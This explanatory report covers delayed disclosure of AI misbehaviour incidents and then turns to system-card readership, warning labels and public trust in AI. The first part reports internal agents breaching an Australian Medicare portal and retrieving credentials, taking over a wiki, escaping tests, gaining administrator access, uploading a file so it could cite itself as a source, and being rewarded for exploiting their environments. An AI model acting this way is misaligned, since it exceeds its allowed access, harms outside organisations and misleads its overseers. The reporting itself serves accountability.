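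A more serious change concerned credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence the model had accessed any, and officials repeated this to their minister eight days later. But in its published apology of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Both times, OpenAI said it had found no access to individual patients' records.

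The apology also covered three other Australian government websites, where the agents' behaviour was less clear-cut. On one site, they failed to get around access controls and apparently downloaded only public material. On another, they used an exposed access key to get survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this data should have been accessible.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that notice was slow because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

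The second reason is believable, since OpenAI's security team had written the email much like an ordinary report of a software flaw. The first is weaker, because OpenAI could have warned Services Australia about the flaw in August and sent the details later. The portal stayed open for another month, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Kwon accepted that the response was not good enough and said OpenAI would now notify people even when its information was incomplete. He said it also monitors models in real time during tests, which had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If that is typical, OpenAI has greatly shortened both delays.

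### What happens without an outside victim

Hugging Face and the Australian government could each announce what had happened to them. When no victim comes forward, the public usually has to wait for the company to disclose the incident or for an outsider to happen upon it. In the wiki case, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German site for software developers. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such an episode doesn't clearly fit any of the EU's categories of reportable incident.

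On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six more incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI disclosed the incidents 38 to 114 days after discovering them. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October 2025, so OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to disclose it.

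ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted it had often held such findings until it had several or could include them in a new model's system card. In the second case, when the public heard the bad news depended on when OpenAI launched the model.

Under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no deadline for complex cases, which can include those that require it to notify someone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Medicare breach would probably count as complex. It was not among the six incidents, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier.

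Other developers have been slow to disclose incidents too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers breaches dating back to April, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Google confirmed the Gemini case in September, four months after the test, and only after a press report. The Indian Express names Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months late. Unless these companies say when they found out, readers can't tell whether they were slow to notice the incidents or chose to delay disclosure.

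### Why searching makes a company look worse

Suppose two companies have each had 100 incidents. The first searches a year of old records, finds 60 incidents, and publishes each within a week of finding it, which is on average six months after it happened. The second doesn't search. It publishes only the two incidents that victims complained about, each within a week of when it happened. The first company appears to have 30 times as many incidents and to be far slower at reporting them. The second company's other 98 incidents don't count against it because nobody has found them.

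OpenAI is in the first company's position. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age. By early October it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models help search about 50 petabytes of records, in a review that goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Critics who use the resulting list of incidents to show that OpenAI is unusually dangerous may be penalising it for searching its records.

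Anthropic also told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is better evidence than silence from a company that hasn't looked, but its value depends on how likely the search was to catch a breach. A search that would catch only half of such breaches could easily miss a single one.

OpenAI shouldn't get full credit for its review. It had the records of the Medicare breach from the start but looked for more victims only after the Hugging Face attack. A long delay in detecting an incident can reflect neglect, a thorough later search, or both. The fairest way to compare companies is therefore by how long they took to give notice after discovering an incident and how much they have searched for incidents. A company that reports none should also have to say how much it has searched.

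### Singapore's call for immediate notice

On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied two days later. He promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but gave no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

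Lehane said some governments want "a really deep analysis" before a company contacts them, while others want to know at once. He thought each government should set its own deadline within a common set of standards, like those for reporting software flaws.

Faster reporting can mean more false alarms. OpenAI uses AI to flag suspicious records for people to check, and some of those flags will be wrong. Services Australia needed five days to confirm one genuine report, and could have missed it among a hundred mistaken ones. Governments can still get both speed and depth, because a company can send a short warning first and a full analysis later. It can also warn the owner of a website privately and wait until the flaw is fixed before telling everyone else.

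The weak point in Lehane's promise is the word "confident", because OpenAI decides when it is confident. Nine days earlier, Kwon had told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify people "even if we don't fully understand the situation". The two statements are compatible if OpenAI only needs to be sure that something happened, but the company could also use Lehane's wording to justify another month of investigation. A deadline counted from the first written record of a suspected breach would be easier to enforce. In the Medicare case, the count would have started by 12 August.

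Companies can tell governments about an incident without telling the public. Lehane said OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them, and otherwise publishes a general account. This is considerate towards victims, who may fear further attacks, but the public may never learn the names of most of the 100 or so organisations OpenAI has contacted.

### What the incidents say about releases

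Developers write system cards about models they are releasing, but most of the damage in the two best-documented cases came from models that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI did not report in any system card published before July that its internal prototypes were escaping from their tests.

These incidents are a poor guide to the everyday risk for customers, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the monitoring in its products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. OpenAI could let an outside evaluator check this by replaying the agents' actions through the monitoring and publishing the result.

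However, these incidents with internal models are also relevant to released ones. A version of Sol with reduced safeguards took part in the Hugging Face attack, so someone who bypassed the commercial version's safeguards might get similar help. On 19 July, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stresses that it trained that model differently from Astra in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. But a fault in training methods can affect more than one model, and the company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

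Delay also means that people judge a release without facts the company already has. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least three weeks, while Australia and the public knew nothing. It emailed Services Australia a week after the launch. The timing gives critics reason to suspect that OpenAI kept the breach quiet to protect the launch. One piece of evidence against this is that OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which was far more embarrassing, on 26 August, eight days before the launch. Internal messages from August would be much better evidence, and California's lawsuit might make some of them public.

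Anthropic's customers had a similar problem for a shorter time. The company published its card for Opus 5 six days before it disclosed the breaches by its other models. The card rated alignment risk "very low", a rating the company raised in September.

Developers could narrow this gap without naming victims or describing any flaw. In a system card, they could state how many incidents involving their models, released or internal, were still under investigation on release day, and when the oldest one came to light. Astra's first customers would then have known on 3 September that there was at least one incident they hadn't heard about.

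## Do disclosures reach users, and what does the gap do to trust?

A note in a system card about unresolved incidents would inform only the people who open the card, and nobody seems to have published how many do. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49 percent of US adults, or roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. If 100,000 of them read a card, that would be fewer than one in a thousand.

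### Who reads the documentation?

Model cards, from which system cards developed, have mostly had technical readers. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that these readers are often developers who want to know whether their own products will comply with laws and guidelines. Even they may not read much of a card, since one interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people "are going to read through all this" at work. Another interviewee thought a standard card looked like the summary of an academic paper, and system cards are far longer.

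Documentation may influence which models developers choose. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers added model cards of about 600 words to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. In the second of two batches, downloads rose significantly compared with a control group. But downloading a model doesn't mean that a developer understood its risks.

Researchers don't seem to have tested a full system card on the public. The closest experiment is by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*. They condensed a report on an AI system's risks and benefits into a card with short phrases and simple tables, then tested both on 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 ordinary people who roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race.

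Each participant used the card for one imaginary supermarket system and the full report for another. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. The ordinary participants had to write an email about the system, either thanking the supermarket for it or asking the supermarket to remove it, and explain why.

Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Ordinary people averaged 1.91 with the report and 2.92 with the shorter card. They also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70 percent preferred it. Compliance experts averaged 2.31 with the report, so they did worse with it than ordinary people did with the card.

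The researchers designed the card themselves and gave credit for mentioning risks and mitigations, which the card presented side by side. A high score shows that people could find and use information, but not that they made a good decision. Even with the card, ordinary people scored slightly below the middle of the scale. Still, the report covered the same material as the card, so length and layout probably explain much of the difference.

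Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which non-experts found a shorter model card easier to understand than a longer one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the shorter card. People may therefore find a long document reassuring partly because of its length.

Shortening a document doesn't help users much if its content is still chosen for engineers. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees looked at prototype AI labels, and one found them "informative at a glance". But they disagreed about whom the labels were for, and one thought people without technical knowledge would probably not understand them.

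Companies can write for ordinary users when they choose to. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes 22 system cards in which Meta tries to explain to general readers how it selects what they see on Facebook and Instagram, and which settings they can change. Those topics are easier to explain than whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and the system cards that cover such risks are very different documents despite sharing the name.

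### Eight hours of reading

A 300-page system card with 400 words on each page contains 120,000 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need 8 hours and 20 minutes to finish it. If the tables and technical terms slowed the reader to 150 words a minute, it would take more than 13 hours. These word counts and reading speeds are assumed, but small changes to them wouldn't make the card readable in an evening. With the same number of words per page, the 244-page card for Mythos Preview would take almost seven hours at 240 words a minute.

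The ordinary participants in Bogucka's experiment were paid, and they spent an average of six and a half minutes on the full report, including the time they took to write the email. At 240 words a minute, a person could read about four pages of a system card in that time. A selective reader can learn a good deal in an hour, but few people would spend that long on the safety documents for an email-writing app.

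### What gets lost on the way

Most people who learn anything from a system card therefore probably learn it secondhand. Journalists have to pick one or two findings, and they often work from the launch announcement because the company has already picked some there. This is how The Next Web came to repeat OpenAI's misleading comparison of Astra's puzzle scores. Researchers and bloggers read system cards more closely, but they write for people who already follow AI, and many care more about catastrophic risks than about everyday errors such as bad tax advice.

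Users can also learn about disclosures through their employers. Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of employed adults use chatbots for work. A company's lawyers might read an AI system's card and then tell staff not to enter customers' details. The staff learn the rule but not the reason for it, so they may still enter their own medical records into a chatbot at home.

AI systems also summarise what people write about AI. About 60 percent of US adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. An earlier Pew study found that people clicked on an ordinary result 8 percent of the time when they saw such a summary and 15 percent when they didn't. Someone who searches for a model's safety record may therefore read an AI summary of news coverage instead of the company's own summary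 of its tests.

If each retelling keeps an important caveat 70 percent of the time, the caveat remains after three retellings about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The details writers drop most easily, such as the number of runs or whether the safeguards were on, often determine what a result means.

The chatbot is the only source that every user sees, and it usually shows a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which is four words compared with 120,000 in the disclosures.

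Second-hand accounts can also be better than the original disclosures, as the reporting on GPT-4o's rushed tests was. Car buyers rely on crash-test ratings without reading the engineers' reports, but AI has no equivalent rating yet.

### A notice for people who use chatbots

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to identify who a report is for and what that reader has to decide, such as where an investor should put money or what a government should regulate. They borrow the idea of "material" information from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out or getting it wrong could reasonably change the reader's decision. A benchmark score may be material to a researcher but useless to a policymaker.

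Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which published the draft disclosure recommendations that the article promotes, and the organisation is a client of Allison-Hope. Their argument is still sensible, but separate reports for different readers would make it easier for a company to tell investors one thing and customers another.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a way to reduce that danger by showing a single record of a model's test results in two forms. Non-technical readers see a summary first, and anyone can switch to a research view that lists the details missing from the published tests. A company could still write a misleading summary, but readers could find the evidence against it in the research view.

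Chatbot users have decisions to make too. The table sketches a one-page notice for an imaginary chatbot, with invented figures.

| What the user has to decide | What the notice could say |
|---|---|
| Can I rely on this answer? | In our tests, it got 6 of 100 everyday questions wrong and 14 of 100 questions about medicines. Check any dose with a pharmacist. |
| Is it just agreeing with me? | It sometimes takes your side when you are wrong. Ask it for the best case against you, and ask a person too. |
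| What can I tell it? | We keep your conversations for 30 days and train on them unless you turn this off in the settings. |
| Can I let it act for me? | In 2 of 1,000 test tasks, it did something the user hadn't allowed. Don't give it access to your bank account or to files you can't replace. |
| Has anyone else checked it? | An outside group spent ten days testing whether it helps with cyberattacks. It didn't test health advice. |
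| What don't you know? | We don't know how often long conversations harm people's mental health. We are still investigating two incidents. |
| What if something goes wrong? | Report it here. We reply within three days and publish the number of reports every month. |

The notice uses "6 of 100" because, as Bogucka's team points out, people who struggle with numbers understand counts better than percentages. Each row should link to the passage in the system card that supports it, so that journalists and sceptical users can check it. The notice should also include the model's name and a date.

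Companies would have trouble filling in some rows. Little is public about how often AI causes harm, and some developers may not know either, since Partnership on AI found that they put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about wider safety problems. An entry reading "We haven't measured this" would still help someone decide whether to rely on a chatbot during a crisis.

### Trust and trustworthiness

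A company might publish a notice like this to gain more trust, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues is the wrong aim. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, she distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which a person or institution has if it is competent, honest and reliable. People do well to trust those who are trustworthy and not others. A disclosure that stops someone from relying on bad medical advice has worked, even if the company loses a customer.

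A fall in trust is not always a success. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of questions about common illnesses correctly but only 60 percent of questions about drug doses, and a user believes it is right 80 percent of the time on both. Her estimate is 10 points too low for illnesses and 20 points too high for doses. If a vague warning lowers both estimates to 70 percent, she is 20 points too low for illnesses and 10 points too high for doses, so her average error is still 15 points. A warning about doses alone could correct the more dangerous mistake without changing her estimate for illnesses.

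### What warnings do to trust

The best recent test of detailed warnings is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* by Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026). They showed 500 US adults five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other participants first read cards that described particular risks, with examples.

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Trust fell further when the cards focused on health. Explaining how chatbots make such errors had no clear extra effect. The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

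Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether participants could tell good answers from bad ones, so the cards might have lowered trust in good and bad answers alike. The fall in trust may still have helped, because without the cards, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most, and the cards lowered their trust more than other people's. People who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. But the researchers measured knowledge with only two questions. Participants also had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, which few people would do for a notice in an app.

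A chatbot may be just as persuasive even when a warning lowers users' trust in it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no banner above the chat, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Some versions of this warning added that such agreement can harm relationships.

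The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The stronger warnings lowered trust a little. Where this effect was largest, the average person who saw a warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group that saw no banner. But none of the warnings reliably made people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues can't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, but they found nothing close to the change that lawmakers who support such labels presumably want.

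One possible explanation is that warnings change what people think about a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The warnings didn't change that feeling. If this explanation is right, the company would do more good by training the chatbot to flatter less, for instance by having it ask questions before it takes sides.

A disclaimer can even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits. Their inference has some basis, since people who admit their weaknesses are often more reliable than people who don't. But "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help users tell good products from bad ones, because a company can add it to either just as easily.

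Experience doesn't necessarily correct misplaced trust either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's judgements of 15 skin lesions and asked how much they trusted each judgement. One group learned beforehand that slightly blurring or rotating a photo could greatly change the system's answer. Learning this had small and inconsistent effects on how well people's trust matched the system's accuracy.

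The set of lesions participants saw made much more difference to how well their trust matched accuracy. This is partly automatic, because the researchers often measured accuracy on the same lesions. The match didn't improve over the 15 cases, but participants never found out which judgements were correct, so they had little to learn from. People who ask a chatbot about a rash often don't find out whether its answer was correct either.

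These experiments support putting an action next to each risk, as the notice does. Zhou's team cites a review of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages work better when they also help people respond to the danger. We don't know whether the notice itself would improve anyone's decisions, but a company could find out by showing it to half of its new users.

### What people say they trust

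Surveys often lump together trust in what AI produces, trust in the companies and trust in the government to control them.

Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults in spring 2026 how often they could trust AI-generated information. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 21 percent said most of the time or almost always, and 76 percent said sometimes or hardly ever. These figures had barely changed in a year, while the share using AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent. At least 30 percent of adults therefore use AI for research without trusting it most of the time.

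People can sensibly use something they don't trust if they check it or if mistakes do little harm, so this need not be the striking contradiction a Quinnipiac professor called it. "Sometimes" may even be the right answer, since a chatbot is much better at some tasks than others. Using AI for medical advice is more concerning. In both the Quinnipiac and Pew surveys, 20 percent of adults said they had done so, and many of them will have had no good way to check what it told them.

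People are even less inclined to trust the companies. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered US voters on 2–4 May 2026. Asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent picked none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10 percent. Veleonis advises business leaders on public opinion, so it benefits if distrust is seen as a serious business problem. The question also asked people to pick a favourite, so someone who trusted all eight companies equally could still answer "unsure".

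CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a different question. Most of the 2,051 US adults polled on 16–18 September doubted that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own.

Trust in the government is no higher. Veleonis found that 58 percent of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI but 83 percent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. AP's October 2026 poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on it. These questions are about politicians, and people might trust a specialist agency more.

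Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI. Groups such as METR come closest to that description, but they have no power to regulate.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of 3,488 adults said it did, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The question measures mood rather than trust, since someone can trust a chatbot's answers completely and still worry that it will take their job.

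### Does secrecy cause distrust?

The timing of Pew's results doesn't fit very well with the idea that all this is due to how little companies disclose. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came between 2021 and 2023. Concern in this group has changed less since then, although leading developers have published much longer system cards and the public has learned of far more incidents. Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so its results don't include reactions to it.

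Fear for jobs is a strong rival explanation. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next 20 years. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, while their general concern about AI kept growing. In the CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

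This is only a correlation. Fear of unemployment could make people distrust AI, distrust could make them more pessimistic about jobs, or an insecure job could cause both. Unfamiliarity with AI is a poor explanation for the distrust, because Search Engine Journal reports that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots, at 66 percent, and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

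People may also be losing trust in institutions generally. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide in a year, and that trust fell in nearly every other kind of institution too (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). But American voters' views vary by company. In the Veleonis survey, approval exceeds disapproval by an average of 20 points for Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, while disapproval exceeds approval by 20 to 42 points for Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI. Anthropic is unpopular even though it publishes some of the longest safety documents in the industry.

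Developers' own warnings could also lower trust, and deservedly so if the warnings are accurate. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column, argues that people naturally become uneasy when the builders of a technology talk about its chances of killing everyone. That is plausible, and Zhou's experiment shows that reading about risks can lower trust, but it tested everyday risks such as bad health advice. The column also blames job losses, science fiction and low-quality AI content, and it gives no evidence that would separate their effects from those of the warnings.

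Trust can also be high where companies disclose little. Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* cites Edelman figures that put trust in AI at 32 percent in the US and between 72 and 87 percent in China, depending on the survey. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, and Jones notes that China tightly controls information. The two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of secrecy, and some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to answer honestly. Still, secrecy doesn't always produce distrust, and it can leave people with more trust than the evidence supports.

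The best evidence that secrecy damages trust comes from experiments on how people react when they find out. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), the communication researchers Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people judged an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else did. This finding suggests that OpenAI lost more trust by letting Australia's prime minister announce the Medicare breach than it would have by making the announcement itself. O'Neill makes the related argument that deception harms trust more than secrecy does.

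Researchers could test how disclosure affects trust by telling one group that an AI company reported an incident within a week, and another that a newspaper exposed the same incident after three months, then comparing how much each group trusted the company. A third group, which heard nothing about the incident, would probably trust the company most. A company that cared only about being trusted might therefore stay silent and hope nobody found out, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

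More disclosure of the current kind might not address people's doubts about motives, because system cards are mostly about risks. Realtid reports that Dario Amodei blames AI's unpopularity on a "crisis of trust", in which people suspect that technology companies and governments are looking for new ways to trick them. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 5 percent thought that the organisations leading AI development represented their interests.
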